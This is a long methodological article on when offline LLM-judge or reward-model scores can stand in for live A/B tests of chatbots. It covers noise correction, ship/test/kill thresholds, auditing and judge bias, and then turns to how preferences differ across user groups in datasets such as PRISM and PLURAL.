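His running example is a support chatbot with a log of 200 past changes. The score is the share of test replies that an LLM judge passes, and the outcome is the share of requests that the chatbot actually resolves. The standard deviation of the changes' true effects is 2 percentage points on the score and 0.3 percentage points on the outcome. The R² between these true effects is 0.6.

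The team has only estimates of these effects. A typical score effect has a standard error of 1 point because the test set is finite, and a typical A/B test has a standard error of 0.3 points. This noise adds to the spread of the estimates. The variance of the score effects rises from 4 to 5, so 80% of it is real, and the variance of the outcome effects rises from 0.09 to 0.18, so 50% of it is real. The R² that the team calculates from its log is therefore

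0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A team that sees 0.24 may abandon a good score. To correct the figure, the team subtracts the noise variances, which it knows from the standard errors of its past tests. The covariance between the two effects needs no correction if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. Its square is 0.216 in this example, so

uncorrected: 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

corrected: 0.216 / ((5 − 1) × (0.18 − 0.09)) = 0.6

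The correction is close to right on average but imprecise. In simulations with 200 changes, a true R² of 0.5, and as much noise as real variation, the uncorrected estimate was 0.37 too low on average and the corrected estimate was 0.03 too high. The corrected estimate had a typical error of 0.17.

The correction also fails badly if the errors in the two effects are correlated. Suppose the team scores the same live conversations that supply the outcome. If the new version happens to get easier questions, both its score and its resolution rate go up, and the two effects seem to move together. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors raises the corrected R² from 0.6 to 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 0.98. The team should therefore calculate score effects for the log on separate, stored prompts.

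Many logs also contain only changes that already looked good offline, because the team never tested the others. This can make the relationship look stronger than it is, even though a narrower range of score effects would usually make it look weaker, because the correction can subtract more noise than the remaining spread contains. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a true R² of 0.6 appears as 1. He gives a correction for this too, but it works only if the team knows what rule it used to pick changes for testing.

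### Ship, test or kill

To decide about a new change, the team needs a prediction of its effect on the outcome and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. In the example, the average past change raised the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05 points. If the effects follow a bell curve, the prediction is

expected outcome effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (measured score effect − 0.5)

The slope is the covariance (0.465) divided by the variance of the measured score effects (5). Because that variance includes noise, a less precise score gives a flatter slope and a prediction closer to the average. Actual outcome effects vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22 points.

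This makes small gains in the score poor evidence. A change that raises it by 1 point has a predicted effect of about +0.10, but there is a 33% chance that it does nothing for the outcome or makes it worse. At 2 points the chance is 19%, and at 2.94 points it falls to 10%. If the team accepts a risk of 10%, it can

- ship any change that raises the score by at least 2.94 points,
- kill any change that lowers the score by at least 3.02 points,
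- run an A/B test on everything in between.

With this rule, the team can ship 14% of changes and reject 6% without testing them. It still has to test the other 80%, even though an R² of 0.6 would be a good result for a real score. Most of the shipped changes score comfortably above the threshold, so only about 5% of them fail to help. That margin shrinks if developers keep adjusting each change until it just passes.

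The threshold depends on the quality of the score:

| Change to the example | Score gain needed to ship |
|---|---|
| None | 2.94 points |
| Standard error of the score effect halved to 0.5 | 2.36 points |
| Standard error of the score effect doubled to 2 | 5.18 points |
| R² of 0.9 | 1.85 points |
| R² of 0.3 | 4.84 points |

Adding test prompts reduces the standard error, so it is often the cheapest way to avoid A/B tests. But it can't raise the R², which depends on what the score measures.

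These thresholds assume that the team knows the true averages and variances, but it has to estimate them from the log. A small log can produce a rule that is too lenient. Schultzberg simulated rules meant to keep the share of harmful releases at or below 5%. Of the logs with 100 changes, 20% produced a rule that broke this limit, as did 6% of those with 400. Few teams have 400 comparable experiments, so a team with a short log should aim for a stricter limit than it needs.

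### Which changes belong in the same log

The rule also depends on the next change resembling past ones. Schultzberg simulated a log with two kinds of change, representing edits to a chatbot's instructions and swaps of its underlying model. The score predicted the outcome well for the edits (R² = 0.72) but hardly at all for the swaps (R² = 0.02). The R² for the pooled data was 0.27. Under a rule fitted to the mixed log and meant to limit harmful releases to 5%, about a tenth of the model swaps shipped, and 10.6% of the shipped swaps were harmful. A rule fitted to the swaps alone would have required a gain of 13.5 points, so every swap would have gone to a live test.

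Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, found a more extreme case in a real log of A/B tests at Meta. They trained a classifier to predict, from a chatbot's reply, whether the user would start a new session within six hours. They then ran candidate versions of the chatbot on 4,832 stored conversations and compared each version's average classifier score with its seven-day engagement in A/B tests. The full log has 489 comparisons between a candidate and its control, from 27 experiments.

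Some of these experiments compared models from different capability tiers. In one batch, 22 such comparisons had a significant live result, and the classifier's score had the wrong sign in all of them. The score was much more reliable within a tier. A team that looked only at the pooled results would not have known which of its decisions were being made worse by the score.

Li and colleagues had already fitted a formula to earlier experiments that combined the classifier's score with three other facts known before launch, including whether the candidate came from a higher or lower tier than its control. They left the formula unchanged and applied it to 113 later comparisons from eight experiments. A "call" here means a prediction that the candidate is better or worse, made only when the interval around the offline estimate excludes zero:

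| | Calls | Confirmed by a significant live result | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tiers, score alone | 32 | 1 | 31 |
| Different tiers, formula | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| Same tier, score alone | 40 | 23 | 0 |
| Same tier, formula | 42 | 25 | 0 |

The remaining calls were for comparisons without a significant live result. This evidence is unusually good because Meta computed every prediction before the experiment ran, although Li and colleagues chose the split by tier afterwards. Nearly all the improvement came from comparisons between tiers. Most routine choices are between candidates in the same tier, where the formula was not clearly better than the score alone and about 40% of its calls were for comparisons with no significant live effect. Li and colleagues therefore use the formula to choose which candidates to A/B test, and use the test results to decide whether to launch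 them.

With a limit of 1,000 scoring calls, scoring 250 conversations that a simulated user continued for three more turns matched the live results better than scoring 1,000 single replies. The advantage was uncertain on a broader set of experiments, but the method takes little effort to try for a product whose failures tend to appear after the first reply.

### Auditing the releases

Once a team adopts the ship/test/kill rule, it stops collecting outcomes for the changes it ships untested, so it can no longer check whether their risk is as low as the rule assumes. In the running example, the team runs live tests only on changes with score effects between −3.02 and +2.94. Developers might learn to write replies that the judge scores higher but that don't solve more problems. Changes with the largest score gains would then stop helping users, while test results in the middle range would look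 much the same as before.

In Schultzberg's simulation of this, any true score gain beyond 2 points slightly reduced the outcome from the seventh period onward. The team kept shipping about 19 of its 150 candidates per period, but 31% of those releases, or about six per period, were harmful, compared with the promised maximum of 10%. Statistical monitoring of the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

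A team can remedy this by running A/B tests on a random sample of its would-be releases anyway. When the simulated team audited 40% of its releases this way, or about eight per period, the same kind of monitoring detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after it began. The team can also use the rule to predict the average effect of the audited releases, which in the example is a gain of 0.38 points in the outcome. A much lower average means that the relationship has changed.

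An audit doesn't have to delay the release, because the team can give the change to most users immediately and keep a small random group on the old version. The team has to pick the releases it audits at random, because developers would probably choose the ones they already doubt.

### A judge that is harder on the new version

Every calculation so far treats errors in the score as noise that averages out. An LLM judge can also make systematic errors, and these are harmless only if they are the same for both versions. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones. The old version's replies are good 63% of the time and the new version's 65% of the time, a true gain of 2 points. The judge's pass rates are then

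old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

new version: 0.90 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 60.25%

The measured gain of 1.70 points is smaller than the true gain but has the right sign. If the judge's error rates stay constant, all effects shrink by the same 15% and the R² doesn't change.

Now suppose the new version writes in a style the judge likes less, so that the judge passes only 87% of its good replies:

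new version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

The three-point difference lowers the new version's result by 3% × 65% = 1.95 points. The measured effect is 1.70 − 1.95 = −0.25 points, so a real improvement looks like a slight decline. Testing more prompts doesn't remove this bias.

If the team knows only that each of the judge's two error rates may differ by up to 3 points between versions, a measured effect of −0.25 could reflect a true effect anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2. To narrow that range, people have to label replies from both versions. They need about 870 good replies from each version to estimate the difference in the judge's pass rate for good replies to within 3 points. For small changes, this labeling can cost more than an A/B test.

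Judge bias is most concerning when a team swaps the underlying model, because LLM judges tend to favour text from their own model. Editing the instructions is less likely to bias the scores, unless it changes the length or tone of the replies. This is another reason to log the two kinds of change separately.

### Two studies of the same headlines

Between 2013 and 2015, the website Upworthy ran tens of thousands of tests in which it randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. Two studies have used the results of these tests to evaluate scores from the language model GPT-4o mini and seem to reach opposite conclusions.

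Persson and colleagues asked whether the model could replace the visitors. They took 417 tests that compared a headline phrased as a question with one that wasn't, and had the model predict each headline's click rate ten times. They then converted the averaged predictions into expected click rates in several ways, using human data from other tests:

| Source of the estimate | Effect of a question headline on the click rate (percentage points) | Share of the human effect |
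|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 | 100% |
| Raw model predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Calibration with boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Calibration with a random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The raw predictions had the right sign but missed most of the effect. Linear calibration failed two checks. Its estimate differed significantly from the human effect. When Persson and colleagues fitted it to the earlier tests and applied it to later ones, its predictions were off by 3.8 standard errors on average. The two flexible methods, which can fit curved relationships, passed both checks.

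An estimate can pass this test and still be far from the human effect. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* (2026), a summary of the work on the company's engineering blog, describes the effect as recovered, but the best estimate was about a third too small. It passed because the margin of error on the gap was about half the size of the human effect, so even a method that missed half of the effect might have passed. The boosted-trees estimate also moved from about −0.10 with five predictions per headline to −0.072 with ten, which suggests that these figures are not very stable. The results support flexible calibration over linear calibration, but they don't show that flexible calibration gets the size of the effect right.

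Schultzberg tried the ship/test/kill rule on 183 tests from the archive. He had the model rate from 0 to 100 how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, then compared the difference in ratings with the difference in clicks. The corrected R² was 0.023. The fitted threshold for shipping was a gain of 134 points, but the largest possible gain was 100, so every headline went to a live test. Most of the variation in the measured effects was real (93% for ratings and 74% for clicks), so noise doesn't explain the weak relationship.

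The two results are compatible, mainly because the model was given different tasks. Persson and colleagues used it to predict clicks, while Schultzberg used it to rate clarity, and a headline that withholds the point of the story may get more clicks because it is unclear. The low R² shows that clarity is a poor proxy for clicks, but the model may still be able to predict clicks directly.

Persson and colleagues estimated the *average* effect of question headlines, but the ship/test/kill rule requires a score that distinguishes between individual changes. Suppose question headlines lower the click rate by 0.6 points in half of the tests and raise it by 0.4 in the other half. A score that predicts −0.1 every time gets the average exactly right but is useless for deciding which question headlines to publish. Persson and colleagues didn't report whether the predicted clicks can distinguish between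 individual changes, which would be a natural next test.

Headlines are also close to the best case for a language model, according to the Spotify summary, because the change is entirely text and the outcome is a single click. A calibration may not last, because the model's provider can update or replace the model. The team then has to refit the calibration, ideally to new live experiments.

### Amazon's chatbot

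Many teams have no log of randomised tests and try to judge a change from ratings before and after it. Zhao, Patterson and colleagues, in *From Metrics to Meaning*, did this for a question-answering chatbot at Amazon. The update was meant to improve the chatbot in general and added source articles on one topic. Users rated only about 3% of answers, so Zhao and colleagues had a language model score answers on six qualities, such as whether an answer kept to its sources and covered the whole question. They then built a surrogate index that predicted users' ratings from the six scores:

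| | Direct estimate from ratings | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted topic | −0.362 (200 answers) | −0.029 (1,264 answers) |
| All questions | +0.164 (134 answers) | −0.059 (3,302 answers) |

For all questions, the two estimates have opposite signs, and both are statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the ratings, because people with strong reactions are more likely to leave one. They consider the index less biased because it covers answers that nobody rated.

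That is possible, but the index was trained on ratings from the same volunteers. Applying it to every answer can correct for which answers get ratings, to the extent that the six scores capture how rated and unrated answers differ. Like the reweighting methods described earlier, it can't correct for unhappy users giving ratings more often than happy users who received equally good answers.

A different explanation is that comparability failed, meaning the same six scores went with different ratings after the update. The number of questions rose from 1,413 in February to 6,616 in March, so many of the March users were probably new or had new kinds of questions. If they were easier to please, ratings could rise while the six scores fell. Zhao and colleagues argue that users were effectively assigned to a version at random because they didn't choose it. But everyone in February had the old version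 and everyone in March had the new one, so the update's effect can't be separated from that of anything else that changed between the months.

The positive direct estimate is itself doubtful. Across all ratings, the share of thumbs-up fell slightly, from 10 of 58 (17%) to 31 of 212 (15%). The estimate of +0.164 is adjusted for the type of user and comes from a subsample of 134 answers, fewer than the 200 for the targeted topic alone. The subsample may therefore account for the conflicting signs more than either explanation does.

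Zhao and colleagues could learn more by applying the index to the 134 rated answers. If it also showed a gain there, users' self-selection in choosing which answers to rate would be a good explanation for the disagreement. If it still showed a decline, self-selection couldn't explain the disagreement, because both estimates would rest on the same answers and users. The index would then be wrong about the people whose ratings it was built to predict, either because comparability had failed or because the update had affected users in a way the six scores don't capture.

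Zhao and colleagues treat the fact that both estimates are negative for the targeted topic as validation, but the direct estimate is twelve times as large and the two confidence intervals don't overlap. They attribute this difference, too, to self-selection, although noise in the six scores would also shrink the index's estimate, as it did for the Upworthy headlines. The study shows how to build an index from sparse ratings, but not that the index can pick the better version. A team in this position should randomise its next update and ask a random sample of users for ratings.

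### When the live test is misleading

The score can be right even when a live test disagrees with it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Hannah Li, 2026) gives an example in which users respond to a better chatbot by making harder requests. The old and new versions both write a usable email for 90% of routine requests. For difficult requests, such as raising a concern about a team's direction, the old version succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%. The new version also writes excellent routine emails more often, and users who get an excellent email trust the chatbot with a difficult request next.

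In the second round, 80 of the old version's 90 remaining users make another routine request, while 80 of the new version's 90 make a difficult one. The success rates are

old version: (80 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.3) / 90 = 83.3%

new version: (10 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.7) / 90 = 72.2%

The new version is at least as good at both kinds of request, yet its overall success rate is 11.1 points lower. If it had received the old version's requests, it would have succeeded 87.8% of the time. Its better answers raised its success rate by 4.5 points, and the harder requests lowered it by 15.6. Scoring both versions on the same stored prompts would have favoured the new one, which is the right choice for most purposes.

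Li proves that the two methods pick the same winner if the gain on identical prompts is large enough compared with how much users' requests have shifted and how unevenly the new version performs across requests. A team can estimate the shift and the unevenness from past data. It should also record live success rates separately for each kind of request, because otherwise a log full of cases where the methods disagree will make a good score look useless.

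### Deciding what to test

For most teams, the score is more useful for choosing which changes to test than for replacing the tests. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* (2026) reports that only about 12% of the company's A/B tests end in a shipped positive result. Suppose a team has 100 ideas, 12 of which would help, and 10 of those 12 score well, along with 35 of the other 88. Testing only these 45 ideas raises the team's success rate from 12% to 22% and saves 55 tests, but the team misses two good ideas. A wrong prediction wastes a test or loses a good idea, but it doesn't release a harmful change to every user, because the team still tests each change first.

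Screening creates the filtered log described above, since the team no longer learns whether ideas with low scores would have succeeded. The team can avoid this by testing a few randomly chosen rejected ideas, say 5 of the 55. If those succeed about as often as the favoured ones, the score isn't helping the team choose.

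## How far preferences differ between groups of users

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in style A or style B. One group of users prefers A 90% of the time and another group prefers it 20% of the time. If 60% of the raters come from the first group, A's share of the votes is

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%

If only 40% come from the first group, it is

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20% = 48%

A reward model trained on the first set of votes scores A higher, and one trained on the second scores B higher, even though no rater's preferences have changed. The order flips when the first group's share falls below 43%. A vendor that starts recruiting in another country could shift the mix of raters that far without the team noticing.

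The pooled score also describes both groups badly. It puts A 0.49 above B, while the true gap is +2.20 in the group that casts 60% of the votes and −1.39 in the other. Choosing A every time agrees with 62% of the votes, whereas scoring each group separately would raise agreement to 86%. The team can't detect the split from the 62% alone, so it has to record who cast each vote.

### What a pooled reward model estimates

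Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks outputs by their *Borda count* when votes depend on information the model isn't given, such as the rater's group. An output's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against the alternatives. The result assumes unlimited votes on randomly chosen pairs.

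Ranking outputs by users' pooled votes can differ a lot from ranking them by how much they help people on average. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college admissions chatbot learns from its customers' preferences. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information lowers the benefit of a reply by 1 point for 80% of customers and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. The average gain is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, but a reply with the information wins only 20% of the votes, so the reward model scores it 1.39 below a reply without it.

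Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't record how much each person cares. They add that giving little weight to strong preferences can be good, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Borda count also differs from majority rule. Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But everyone prefers B to C, so B's average share is (40% + 100%) / 2 = 70%, compared with 60% for A, and the reward model scores B highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count. If raters never see C, A scores higher than B, so adding a poor reply to the comparisons can change which of two good replies scores higher.

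A pooled score does less harm when people differ only in random, individual ways than when groups consistently want different things. If tastes scatter around the average in the same way for every output, ranking outputs by score gives the same order as ranking them by average benefit.

Preferences may differ because of the instructions raters received rather than the raters themselves. Anthropic's public preference data contain some comparisons made for helpfulness and others made for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. The reply explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two. A drop like that is a sign that two sources reflect different preferences, though it doesn't show what the difference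 is.

Pooling votes causes the same problem for leaderboards. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) into four groups by prompt language. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model on the pooled votes but was noticeably weaker in some languages. Choosing randomly among four models, with suitable probabilities, gave the worst-served group a better result. Most companies can't release a product that picks randomly among four models, but they can report the lowest win rate in any group alongside the average.

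### What people ask and how they judge

People who write in different languages also ask different questions, so the LMArena split doesn't show that they judge replies differently. Suppose business and private customers have the same preferences, and both prefer version 13 of a support chatbot to version 12 on 70% of billing questions and 40% of refund questions. Business customers, who ask about billing 70% of the time and refunds the rest, prefer version 13 in 61% of comparisons. Private customers, who ask about billing 30% of the time, prefer it in 49%. The team can correct for this difference by reweighting topics. If the groups judged the same replies differently, the team would need votes from both.

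The PRISM dataset contains both kinds of difference. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants wrote their own opening prompt, saw replies from up to four models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Some conversations were about anything they liked, and others were about their values or a controversial subject. Each of the 68,371 ratings is linked to a detailed profile of the person who gave it.

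What people asked about depended somewhat on who they were. Kirk and colleagues sorted the prompts into 22 topics and tested whether traits such as age, religion and region predicted which topics people chose. About 11% of these relationships were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region did. But a mixture of people asked about every topic.

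Some participants happened to ask the same question. For instance, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed when the prompt was the same. This suggests real differences in judgment, but the participants saw replies from different models, which could also explain some of the difference.

The models' rankings also differed between regions. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. These shifts are weaker evidence of regional differences than they seem, because Kirk and colleagues also found that samples of 100 people gave very unstable rankings of the top ten models.

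In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK talked to two unnamed models at once, from a set of 28, and picked the better one. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British participants under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

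Participants chose their own topics, so the age gap may reflect what younger and older people talk about. Ranks also exaggerate small differences. Many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, and a change of a point or two in win rate can move a model several places when others are closely matched with it. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants. Their finding that age matters more than ethnicity or politics is plausible, but a team would do better to compare win rates across groups on its own product.

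People are also inconsistent in their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of replies twice, three days apart, and preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Two people who disagree about a pair may therefore have the same preferences, so measuring how far groups differ requires comparing disagreement between groups with disagreement within them.

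To do that, the team shows the same pairs of replies to people from both groups. If shares p₁ and p₂ of the two groups prefer the first reply in a pair, then

average agreement within groups − agreement between groups = (p₁ − p₂)²

In the opening example, two people from the first group agree 82% of the time, two from the second agree 68% of the time, and one from each agree 26% of the time. Agreement within groups averages 75%, so the difference is 0.75 − 0.26 = 0.49, and its square root, 0.70, is the 70-point gap between the groups. If agreement averaged 65% within groups and 64% between them, the typical gap would be 10 points, since √0.01 = 0.10. With 200 pairs and five people from each group judging every pair, the team can reliably detect a typical gap this way only if it is about 15 points or more.

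### Replies that are too similar to reveal a difference

Even a well-designed panel can't reveal a disagreement if all the replies it sees are alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues demonstrated this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), with a survey of 15,000 people from nationally representative samples in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four replies to everyday chatbot prompts. The researchers had edited three of the replies to express different values, for example by comforting a bereaved person in religious or secular terms.

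Everyone chose from the same replies, translated where necessary, so the survey isolates differences in judgment. Preferences varied widely within every country, so nationality is a poor guide to what an individual wants. But some of that variation is chance, because each participant saw only 20 of the 60 prompts, or about seven for each of the two main value scales if the prompts were evenly divided. People who picked at random among the three edited replies would typically score about 0.15 from the middle of a 0-to-1 scale. Comparing each person's scores on two halves of their prompts would show how much of the variation is stable.

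Zhang and colleagues then gave the prompts to 21 language models. Nearly all of the models' English replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered the positions of only 41% of the people surveyed. When a typical model wrote four replies to a prompt, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Recruiting diverse raters doesn't solve this problem, because raters can't choose a reply that isn't offered. Using the PRISM prompts and replies, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the reply that best fitted a given value and trained models on those choices. The trained models barely moved towards that value.

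Asking one model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60%. Models trained on choices among such replies expressed the intended value better than the original model did in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the results, so this shows that a model can learn the differences but doesn't show whether people like the result. Still, a team that finds no disagreement between its user groups should check whether the replies they compared expressed different values.

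Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people compared the same replies, so researchers can study how people disagree about them.

### Who takes part

A dataset can include people from many countries and still overrepresent some groups. Kirk and colleagues recruited 300 people in each of the US and the UK, matched to the census on age, sex and ethnicity, and ran 33 national studies elsewhere. But all the participants spoke English, and the sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

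Researchers also tested how much the choice of raters matters. They let a random group from the US sample choose the model its members rated highest, then checked how well that choice suited everyone else. Groups of 10 picked a worse model more often than groups of 100. When 100 men chose, the population as a whole was worse off than when 100 representative people did. When 100 white people chose, the population did at least as well on average, but this average hid a worse result for non-white people.

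*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) criticises the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets. More than 65% of PRISM's participants are white, and over 40% come from the US or UK. The paper counts three non-Western countries in Community Alignment, though only Brazil and India could qualify. It also argues that both datasets mostly record which assistant reply people like, without isolating the cultural values behind the choice.

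PLURAL is based on a long-running international survey about work, family, religion and similar subjects. Language models turned the answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries into invented requests for advice, each with a reply the person would supposedly prefer and one they wouldn't.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | PLURAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 | 2,000 survey respondents |
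| Countries | 75 | 5 | 20 |
| Data | 68,371 ratings | 233,319 comparisons | About 500,000 synthetic preferences |
| Same replies judged by many people | No | Yes, for 2,582 prompts | Nobody judged the replies |

PLURAL has far better samples of each country's population, but it uses synthetic preferences instead of human judgments. A simple classifier could tell which of five countries a person came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% of the time using the synthetic preferences, compared with 20% by guessing. This suggests that the synthetic preferences kept much of the survey's information about values. However, the language models were given each person's demographic profile when they wrote the replies, so some of the accuracy may come from stereotyped local detail.

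Agarwal and colleagues also trained models on the data for individual countries and showed the models' replies to 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan, who judged them more typical of their country's values than replies from comparison models. Their judgments don't show which replies they would rather receive, and the researchers had picked the prompts on which the models differed most. PLURAL is a good source of questions on which groups might disagree, but a team building a preference score still needs people to vote on the answers.

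### Whose opinions a finished reward model matches

A team that downloads a reward model usually knows little about the people whose preferences it was trained on, but can test its scores directly. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score every possible answer to 493 questions from US opinion polls, then converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Elle also ran a second test using the PRISM dataset.

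How closely the scores matched people's opinions depended mainly on the reward model. On PRISM, the match with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across reward models, where 1 is perfect. The order of the groups, from best to worst matched, varied less between models. On the opinion polls, these rankings had an average correlation of 0.67, and the scores best matched the views of Southerners with less formal education. Adding a description of a group to the prompt did not reliably bring the scores closer to that group's views.

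This is weak evidence that the reward models favour Southerners' opinions. A reward model that gives all answers similar scores yields nearly equal percentages, which resemble the views of any evenly divided group. Every such model would match the most divided groups best, without having learned anyone's opinions. The seven models are also old, and choosing a poll answer is unlike judging a chatbot's reply.

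A more recent experiment avoids this difficulty by holding the reply fixed. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a person as black or white, or as female or male. They kept the pairs where this difference shouldn't affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. Then they scored identical replies under both prompts with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the public reward model that predicted Arena votes on code poorly.

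| | White instead of black | Male instead of female |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in the score | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| Comparisons in which the score was higher | 69.0% | 73.8% |

If the scores are in log odds, a gap of 0.24 corresponds to a 56% to 44% preference between two replies. A team that compared average scores for men and women could therefore conclude that its chatbot serves women worse, even if both receive identical replies. It could also conclude that a chatbot is fair when it actually serves men slightly worse.

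When the team compares two versions on the same prompt, most of this bias cancels, as would a constant added to every Bradley–Terry score, but a smaller part remains. Demir and colleagues found that replies the chatbot had written for the male prompt scored 0.379 higher under that prompt than under the female one, while replies written for the female prompt scored only 0.088 higher under the male prompt. Half the difference between these gains, about 0.15, is a bonus that a reply gets under the prompt it was written for. For race, the bonus is about 0.09. A version that tailors its cooking instructions to the user's sex could therefore beat one that doesn't, even on the same prompts.

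Demir and colleagues tested one reward model with explicit descriptions of users' backgrounds, so the size of the bias may differ for other scores or for users whose background shows only in their name or way of writing. Any team can repeat the test on its own score without hiring raters by changing the description in a few hundred prompts and rescoring the same replies. To find out whether a chatbot really serves one group worse, the team has to measure outcomes in each group.

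### One score for everyone or one for each person

If preferences differ both between groups and within them, the logical next step is a separate reward model for every user. Gârbacea (2026) argues for this in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, writing that training on pooled votes serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, a model trained on all of their votes becomes direct and suits the 40% badly. The problem grows with the number of traits. If 60% of people are in the majority on each of three unrelated traits, such as directness, formality and length, only 22% are in the majority on all three.

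Gârbacea acknowledges that personal models could trap people in their existing views or manipulate them, and proposes limits on what a model may adapt. The paper's main evidence that personalisation works is a gain of 15% to 30% on LaMP. This benchmark compares models' output with reference answers, so a model can do well on it without users preferring its output.

Two years after PRISM, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, for *PRISM-X*. The participants talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers had trained the second on everyone's PRISM preferences together, and the third on the same data with a small set of extra parameters for each participant. The fourth had no further training but received a description of the participant in its instructions.

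| Model | First choice after one reply | Average rating out of 100, compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained on personal preferences | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Pooled training achieved three quarters of the gain in ratings. The personal model's extra 1.5 points were statistically significant, but its lead in first choices was only borderline significant. After a full conversation, the two models did not differ significantly in how often people ranked them first. On average, then, training on a diverse pool did not produce the mediocre compromise that Gârbacea predicts.

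Part of the explanation may be that nearly everyone prefers longer replies. The two trained models wrote about 355 characters in their first reply, against 306 for the ordinary one, and each extra 100 characters raised the odds of being chosen by 57%. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personal model kept a clear advantage over the ordinary one, while the pooled model's advantage shrank much more. Personal training therefore seems to have captured something besides length. The descriptions in the prompt did badly largely because they led to shorter replies, so that result is weak evidence of how descriptions would perform with the more capable models and better prompts that companies use.

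The small margin doesn't prove that people's preferences are nearly the same. According to Zhang and colleagues, PRISM has a median of only 19 comparisons per person, which is very few for learning an individual's taste. Kirk and colleagues add that the pooled model may already have been partly personal, because people who ask about different things can get different styles of answer. An average gain of 1.5 points could also come from a large gain for a minority and none for everyone else, which is the case that worries Gârbacea. Out-of-date data are a less likely explanation, since 92% of participants said the preferences they had written down two years earlier still applied.

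PRISM-X is the better guide for a team deciding what to build because people judged the results. A pooled score from a varied set of raters is a reasonable start. The team should then check its accuracy in each large user group, and give a group its own score only if one trained on that group's votes is clearly more accurate. Personal scores make sense for products whose users each leave dozens of judgments.

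### Simulated users

Collecting votes from every group is expensive, so many researchers use language models to simulate users instead. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant. GPT-4o received the person's demographic details, values and stated preferences, and ranked the same four models.

When the simulated users held their own conversations, the estimated overall strengths of the four models correlated at 0.98 with those from real people. When they read the real participants' conversations instead, the correlation was 0.99, although they ranked the pooled model above the personal one. However, high correlations are easy to get with only four models, and a simulator could reproduce the overall ranking by giving every participant the same average opinion.

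The simulation predicted individuals' preferences poorly. GPT-4o identified a participant's favourite model 40.1% of the time after reading their actual conversations and 32.3% of the time after holding its own, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings predicted their favourite much better, though far from perfectly, since the model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first in 68.8% of cases. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it also ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the one in the last position best 7.2% of the time, while real people slightly preferred the last.

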